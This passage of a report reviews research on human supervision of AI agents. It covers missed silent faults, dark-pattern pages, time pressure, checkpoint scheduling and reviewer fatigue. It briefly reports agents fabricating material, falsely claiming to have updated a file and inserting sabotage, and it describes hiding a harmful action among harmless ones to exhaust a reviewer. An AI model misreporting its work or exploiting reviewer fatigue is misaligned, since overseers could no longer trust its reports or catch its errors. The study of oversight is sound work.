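In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never checked for a risk specific to the task. Many reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code, which is a weak safeguard. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The agents checked their finished work more than 99% of the time, and about 93% of the errors they reported were real. But their checks missed many wrong answers, and they fixed only about half of the real errors they found.

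Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent faults, up from 10 of 36. They did extra checking about as often as before, but were clearly better at recognising a fault. Their confidence barely changed. One participant said the results had made them think there "might be a trap in the questions", so some of the improvement may have come from participants knowing they were being tested.

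### Skill helped, but experience with agents did not

Python beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners, who fixed two of 12 faults, and seven advanced programmers.

People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI were no better at noticing faults than people who rarely did. Regular use evidently doesn't teach people to check agents' work, perhaps because nobody tells them about the faults they miss. The less skilled programmers weren't correspondingly less confident, so they had little reason to ask for help.

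In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had encountered a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible. They may have learned what to look for, or they may have reported the failure only because they found it easy to notice.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. One successful task may have been enough to restore their trust. However, the second figure comes from just six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they call it suggestive. Across all the silent faults, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

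### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Supervising an agent can also change what people look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied web pages designed to push visitors into choices against their own interests, such as giving away personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on eight others by watching recordings they could pause. Letting a recording play on counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection.

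In the paper's detailed results, people fell for the manipulation less often when they supervised the agent in ten of the 16 tasks, and more often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. The paper says that supervisors did better in 14 tasks, which these results don't support. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one or two people could change the result for a task.

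The agent may also be responsible for much of the success. In tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. With a supervisor, the success rate was at least 91% in each of those 11 tasks but between 25% and 82% in the five where the agent asked. People working alone did even worse on most of those five, so the agent's questions probably helped, but many supervisors still approved what the page steered them toward.

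Supervisors reported noticing nothing manipulative about the page in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live view, often missing actions as they did. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

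Many supervisors protected themselves by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. That can work even if they never identify the manipulation, but it won't catch a fault like the ignored refund, where the agent does nothing that looks odd.

### How experienced developers check

Professionals who use agents every week don't check everything either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits and gave instructions before starting, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

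When reviewing, they relied on four shortcuts, and other evidence gives reason to doubt each of them:

- **Treating the plan as a record of the work.** Agents sometimes depart from a plan that the user has approved, as the reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* showed.
- **Treating passed tests as proof.** Every silent fault in the coding experiment passed the automatic checks.
- **Skimming for anything odd.** A program that ignores refunds can look perfectly tidy.
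- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** This is where the reviewer is least able to find a mistake, as the beginners' results suggest.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". The feature worked, but a reviewer who doesn't know the language can read every line and still miss a subtle fault. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, but both agents can misread an unclear request in the same way.

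The developers also adjusted their checking to the job. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because reviewing everything would take too long. That seems fair for a prototype that nobody will rely on. We can't tell from the interviews how many faults the shortcuts let through, because the developers could describe only the faults they had found.

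### Which everyday faults need an expert

None of these studies gives a detection rate for someone checking a travel booking. Programmers had tools that ordinary users lack, including automatic checks and a way to run their own tests. On the other hand, many everyday results are easier to read than code. How far the findings carry over depends on what a person needs in order to see the fault:

| Fault | What would reveal it | Who could spot it |
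|---|---|---|
| The car is booked for the wrong day | comparing the booking with the ticket | anyone with the ticket |
| A hotel search includes rooms without free cancellation | looking at the search filters | anyone who thinks to look |
| A club's accounts ignore refunds | checking a member who got one | anyone who knows about the refund |
| A tax form claims an expense that isn't allowed | comparing the claim with the rules | someone who knows tax law |

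*ReUseIt* (2025) suggests that people can find the simpler faults. Its participants inspected web tasks that agents had failed to complete, and mostly found basic but important mistakes, such as search filters the agent hadn't applied. But they knew the agents had failed and had been asked to help them recover. A user who receives a neat list of hotels has no such reason to look for a mistake.

Expertise helps a reviewer think of what might have gone wrong and recognise a wrong answer. Ordinary users can often recognise wrong answers about their own affairs. A club treasurer who can't program still knows that a member with a full refund owes nothing, but may not think of refunds when the total looks plausible. People also miss faults that take only everyday knowledge to spot, as they did with the aquarium calculations in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study.

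Dissanayake and colleagues propose that interfaces highlight untested requirements, but they didn't test whether this works. A line such as "I have not compared the pickup date with your ticket" would point the user to the right check, as a stated assumption would. For the tax form, the user would still need an expert or a reliable outside source, because they would know that nobody had checked the rules but not what the rules are.

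### Do planted faults exaggerate the problem?

One objection to the coding experiment is that the researchers chose the faults and made sure they would pass the checks. Different faults could have produced a rate much higher or lower than 39%, since the rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The participants also had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

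The objection is a good reason not to treat 39% as a general rate, but silent faults also occur when researchers haven't introduced them. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* discovered that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files, although it had reported updating it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents fabricated material and made calculation errors in ordinary work tasks.

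Planted faults may make people look better at checking than they are. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks, and participants learned after the first round that they had missed things. People using a real agent that is usually right have less reason to expect faults, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

Most of the evidence for this comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed in one artificial baggage task. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people could distinguish rare targets about as well as common ones, but wanted more evidence before reporting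 one. Professionals were not reliably better than novices at resisting this shift.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling examples for AI systems show the same effect as people reading X-rays. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it didn't reduce misses in one condition where the event appeared 10% of the time. Individuals in that condition missed the event more than half the time, so a majority would tend to miss it too. Having a second person check an agent's work may therefore help less than one would hope.

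Higher stakes would probably help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards made people better at finding rare targets, but rarity had a stronger influence than reward. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, also raised detection but caused more false alarms. A product that planted occasional mistakes to keep its users alert might also cause more false alarms.

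Checking an agent's work differs from searching an image, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect. They also found that it was larger when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right, and users of agents seldom get such prompt feedback. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices did not miss rare targets more often than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. An obvious fault such as a wrong date may likewise remain easy to spot even if it is rare, provided the user looks at the date.

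More reliable agents should still leave people with fewer undetected faults. Suppose an agent makes a silent fault in 100 of 300 tasks and its user misses 61 of them, about the rate in the coding experiment. If a better agent makes only six such faults, the user could miss all six and still be better off. But the user's checking would then have caught nothing, and a company relying on it to catch serious faults would have no protection against those six.

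## Supervising under time pressure

Many of the experiments described so far let people check an agent's work for as long as they liked. The airport user can't, because the driver cancelled at 6:40, the flight leaves at 9:40, and reading what the assistant has done leaves less time to get to the airport.

### Four ways to run short of time

Time pressure has at least four sources, which call for different remedies:

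| Source | Example | What gives the user more time |
|---|---|---|
| An outside deadline | The flight leaves at 9:40 | Starting earlier, or taking a later flight |
| A fast agent | It archives a message every second | Pausing or slowing the agent |
| A queue | Ten agents are waiting for answers | Running fewer agents, or letting them find some answers themselves |
| The wish to finish | The user wants to go to dinner | Deciding to stay longer, since nothing else sets the limit |

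These remedies can conflict. A slower assistant is easier to follow, but if the flight leaves at 9:40, it also uses up the morning.

Fatigue differs from time pressure because rest cures it, and either can occur without the other. For example, a well-rested user with a taxi waiting outside is under time pressure.

Agents write faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced the equivalent of 25 to 35 words a second, while an adult reads about four. It also cites a figure from Anthropic that one request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of text, which would take more than 13 minutes to read. Comparing writing and reading speeds overstates the problem for users who only want to see payments and outgoing messages. Those users need consequential actions to arrive slowly enough for them to judge.

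### One fast agent and ten slow ones

Two hypothetical users show how the sources differ. The first user has one agent that archives a message every second, but the user needs five seconds to judge each message. After a minute, the agent has archived 60 messages and the user has judged 12. Pausing the agent solves the problem, because the user can then judge the other 48 in four minutes.

The second user has ten slow agents, each of which asks one question every ten minutes and waits for the answer. If each answer takes 30 seconds, answering takes up half of the user's time. But the user also has to recall what each agent is working on, and if that takes another 30 seconds per question, it takes up the other half. When all ten agents ask at once, the last one gets its answer ten minutes later. A pause button doesn't help, because the agents have already stopped.

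Neither user has an outside deadline, yet both run out of time within ten minutes, before they have had much chance to tire. Fatigue would show up later, for example if the second user gave worse answers in the third hour even when only two agents were waiting. A break would restore that user's attention but lengthen the queue. Wanting to finish could make either case worse. For example, the first user might leave the agent running because dinner is ready, even though pausing it would do no harm.

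### Sharing one person among several agents

Developers already work like the second user. Of the 14 whom Long and colleagues interviewed, eight usually ran three coding sessions at once, and some had run many more. They tended to create the queue themselves by starting another session so as not to waste time waiting for the first. One who ran five or six agents described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others didn't notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, or lost track of which session was doing what.

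The researchers then built a tool that plans the work, keeps a log for each agent and shows which one needs attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed work at a 63% higher rate and said that keeping track took less effort. At their peak, they also ran an average of one more agent at once, so they probably used some of the attention they saved to supervise more work. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. This suggests that a better display can help people keep up with a queue without making each judgement easier.

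Another approach is to send the person fewer questions, in a better order. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a detail it needs. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the detail, do work that doesn't need it, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The researchers look for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty for delay, searching, interrupting and answering.

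Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point an agent should stop searching and ask the user. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user's seat preference is somewhere in their email, and that a search finds it half the time if it's there. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that the email doesn't contain the answer.

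An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask the person a question early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question. Which question the person should answer next depends on everything else in the queue, so scoring each agent separately can't always identify the best one.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the researchers' method had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a test with real AI agents. No people took part in either test, and the model assumes that the person always answers correctly, however many questions are waiting. The results therefore show how to shorten the queue of questions, but not how well people judge when they have a queue to answer.

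### The missing deadline experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured the effect of a deadline directly, by giving some supervisors of agents a tight deadline and others a loose one. A few studies have set the same time limit for all participants.

*HANSEL* (2026) comes closest to testing whether ordinary users can supervise an agent under time pressure. Fourteen people at a university checked a web agent's answers to eight everyday questions, such as whether a family would save money with a museum membership. Eight of the participants had never used an AI product's agent mode. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes per question to accept or correct the answer. For half the questions, they used an ordinary interface that showed the agent's answer, its sources and a list of its steps. For the rest, they used a new interface that also showed the few web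 pages the answer depended on, with the relevant parts highlighted.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Time, when the person got it right | 168 s | 130 s |
| Wrong agent answers that people corrected | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Correct final answers overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People were reliably faster and more confident with the new interface, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned trace, which they also tested with a five-minute timer, showed a similar pattern. Highlighting the evidence could help someone in a hurry, because it saved more than half a minute per question with no apparent loss of accuracy. But people who answered correctly had about two minutes to spare on average, so the limit may have put little pressure on them. A researcher was also present and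 had asked for correct answers, so participants may have checked more than they would at home.

The other limits were more generous. *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy protection for web agents, gave people 15 minutes per task, mainly to keep them from spending too long on jobs the agent couldn't finish.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their coding experiment. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", and explained that they would accept lower quality to get the job done. Another said that when very busy, they might not notice they were doing it. A software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that reading every request would defeat the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These accounts are good evidence that people recognise haste as a reason for checking less, but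 they can't show how many more faults get through. People also can't report haste they don't notice.

In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Spending longer can help people catch a fault, but catching one also adds time because they then have to repair and retest the code. People may also have spent longer on tasks they understood well enough to question. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the faults they missed. They had no deadline and moved on when they were satisfied, so any time limit was self-imposed.

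*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) supplies the missing comparison by having the same people make AI-assisted decisions with and without time pressure. The researchers expected people in a hurry to accept more wrong advice if they saw the AI's recommendation first, but not necessarily if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. They found that time pressure did change how people behaved. Of the three kinds of evidence, this is the strongest about cause but the least applicable to supervising an agent. A person who gets a recommendation can still reject it, whereas a person supervising an agent may have to reconstruct a dozen actions, some of which have already taken effect.

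### What drivers can do in ten seconds

Researchers have measured how quickly drivers take back control of an automated vehicle when it signals them to. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device.

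In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. The median response took about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching and 6.1 seconds for those busy with something else, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, combines a warning period with a safe default to allow for differences in how quickly drivers respond. After the car asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stop if the driver still doesn't respond. Ten seconds is enough for a typical driver but not for everyone. A severe fault can shorten the wait.

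The combination applies to agents better than the number does. A driver who looks up sees the road and already knows how to steer and brake, but a user who gets a message at breakfast about a cancelled booking has to work out which booking it was, what the assistant has tried since, and what it may still do. In Yang and colleagues' TaskVM study, people who were already watching the screen took more than a minute to intervene. Takeover times also record when a driver begins to respond, not when the driver understands the situation.

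However, an assistant can hold an email as a draft for an hour, whereas a car at motorway speed can't wait. A purchase falls in between, because the price may rise or the last seat may sell. Stopping is also a suitable default for a car in most emergencies, but if an assistant stops when a ride is cancelled, the user could miss a flight.

### Choosing when to check

If users have little time, it matters when an agent asks them to check its work. Most agents show their work at the end, and a user who then finds an early mistake has to wait while the agent repeats everything after it. Checking after every step avoids this but can take longer than doing the job by hand. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) look for the best compromise.

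They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, and saw a regular cycle:

1. **Confirm:** the user looks at the result and decides whether it's right.
2. **Diagnose:** if it's wrong, the user goes back through the steps to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** the user tells the agent what to do instead.
4. **Redo:** the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time this cycle takes until the whole task is right. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time is

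T(i, j) = confirm + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σₘ P(first mistake at step m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish the task once the user has confirmed step *j*. The sum covers every step where the first mistake could occur. The program works backwards from the last step, which is always checked, and finds the best next checkpoint from each earlier position.

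An invented two-step task shows the trade-off. An agent chooses a recipe and then fills a shopping cart with the ingredients. Confirming takes the user 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 10, and redoing a step takes the agent 60. (The time to type a correction is the same under both plans, so the example leaves it out.)

If each step comes out right 80% of the time, one attempt at a step costs 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 24 seconds on average, apart from the original work. A step needs 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 attempts, so checking each step takes 30 seconds per step, or 60 in total. With a single check at the end, a wrong recipe means filling the cart again too, and the expected time is 67 seconds. A more reliable agent reverses the result:

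| Chance that each step is right | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 s | 67 s |
| 95% | 28 s | 22 s |

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

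The benefit of checkpoints depended on when the agent made its mistake. They cut the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation was quicker because people had fewer steps to think about, but they spent more time confirming overall. Most of the time saved came from waiting less for the agent to redo its work. That suits someone sitting at the screen, but someone packing a bag while the agent works might prefer one interruption at the end, even if the job takes half a minute longer.

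The test also favoured checkpoints because six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, whereas an agent with the reliability assumed in the model would make a mistake in about two thirds of its runs. The two-step example shows that the case for frequent checks weakens as agents improve.

A more serious limit is that the model treats people's checks as reliable. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials, and other experiments have found much higher failure rates when the result looks finished. The model also counts only time, so a wrong recipe and a wrong bank transfer differ only in how long they take to redo. The researchers suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The study set no deadline, so it can't show whether people in a hurry would use the checkpoints or click past them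 without checking.

### A reviewer who wears out

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks how many actions an agent should send to a person at all. The model starts with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action. After a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, the chance of catching one falls with each further review:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

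A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is fully reliable for the first 25 actions. Reliability drops to 60% by the 45th action and never goes below 20%.

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A language model scored the risk of each, and actions above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer. If the threshold was high, dangerous actions ran without review. If it was low, the reviewer wore out and approved them anyway. The safest setting was in between:

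| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through | The same, if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The same weakness helps an attacker, who can hide one harmful action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

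Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, so the result that more review can be less safe follows from that assumption. The paper acknowledges this and calls for a human study. The assumed performance of fresh reviewers looks much too generous. In Anthropic's test with paid coding testers, people stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If fresh reviewers miss that much, fatigue can do less further harm, and finding a better reviewer matters more than keeping the current one from tiring.

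The curve also models fatigue by the number of reviews, regardless of how much time the reviewer has for each one. It predicts that a reviewer with an hour for each action would tire just as fast as one with two seconds, so it can't show how a rested person performs with too little time.

### Can people still supervise agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are the most pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires. An agent produces more than its user can follow, so the user resorts to quick approvals. Because the user does less of the work, their skill and awareness of what is happening decline, and they are least prepared to step in when the agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

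Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as a success. The agent could then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would lead to more quick approvals.

Their title overstates their position, since they blame current designs and propose remedies. Some remedies deliberately slow users down, for example by asking them to record their own decision before they see the agent's. Others group related actions into one review, or plant known errors to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention. Employers could also require breaks and rotate people between tasks.

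The paper reports no new experiment and bases its argument on evidence from earlier automation, studies of people writing essays with AI, and developers' accounts of their own work. The feedback loop it predicts is plausible but not demonstrated. The best support for the pessimists comes from experiments on missed faults. Long and colleagues cite one with more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. This shows that the developers supervised poorly, but not that using agents had made them worse at it.

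One objection is that people will adapt to supervising agents, as they did to using search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They are right about the difference, but it doesn't establish how well people will learn to supervise. Finding out would take studies lasting months, in which ordinary users are told about the faults they missed.

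Some of their remedies also take time, such as writing down a decision first or answering a question like "what assumption does this approval rest on?" That delay may be what users need if their only pressure is the wish to finish, but it adds to the problem for users with an outside deadline. Breaks and rotation require an employer with other staff, which the airport user at 6:40 doesn't have.

The more hopeful view is that people can supervise well if agents ask less often and at better moments, and if the software delays irreversible effects and has a safe default. Zhou and colleagues' study supports part of this. Well-placed checks saved time and people liked them, but every mistake in the tasks was repairable. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that experienced developers often don't need to watch live, but their tasks were small, and the researchers call for studies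 of longer and more complex ones.

The case for delays and defaults rests more on how they work than on experiments. However tired or rushed the user is, software can hold an email before sending it or block a deletion when the user doesn't answer a request for approval. Neither measure helps when the delay itself causes harm.

Each view therefore seems right about a different kind of work. The pessimists have the better case when a person must follow a fast agent live, because no display can make someone read 30 words a second. If the action can wait, the optimists are more persuasive, since the software can give the user time to review it. An outside deadline is hard for both views to address. The airport user's best protection is probably still a spending rule set the night before, because neither a pause nor a well-placed checkpoint at 6:40 can give them more time before the flight.
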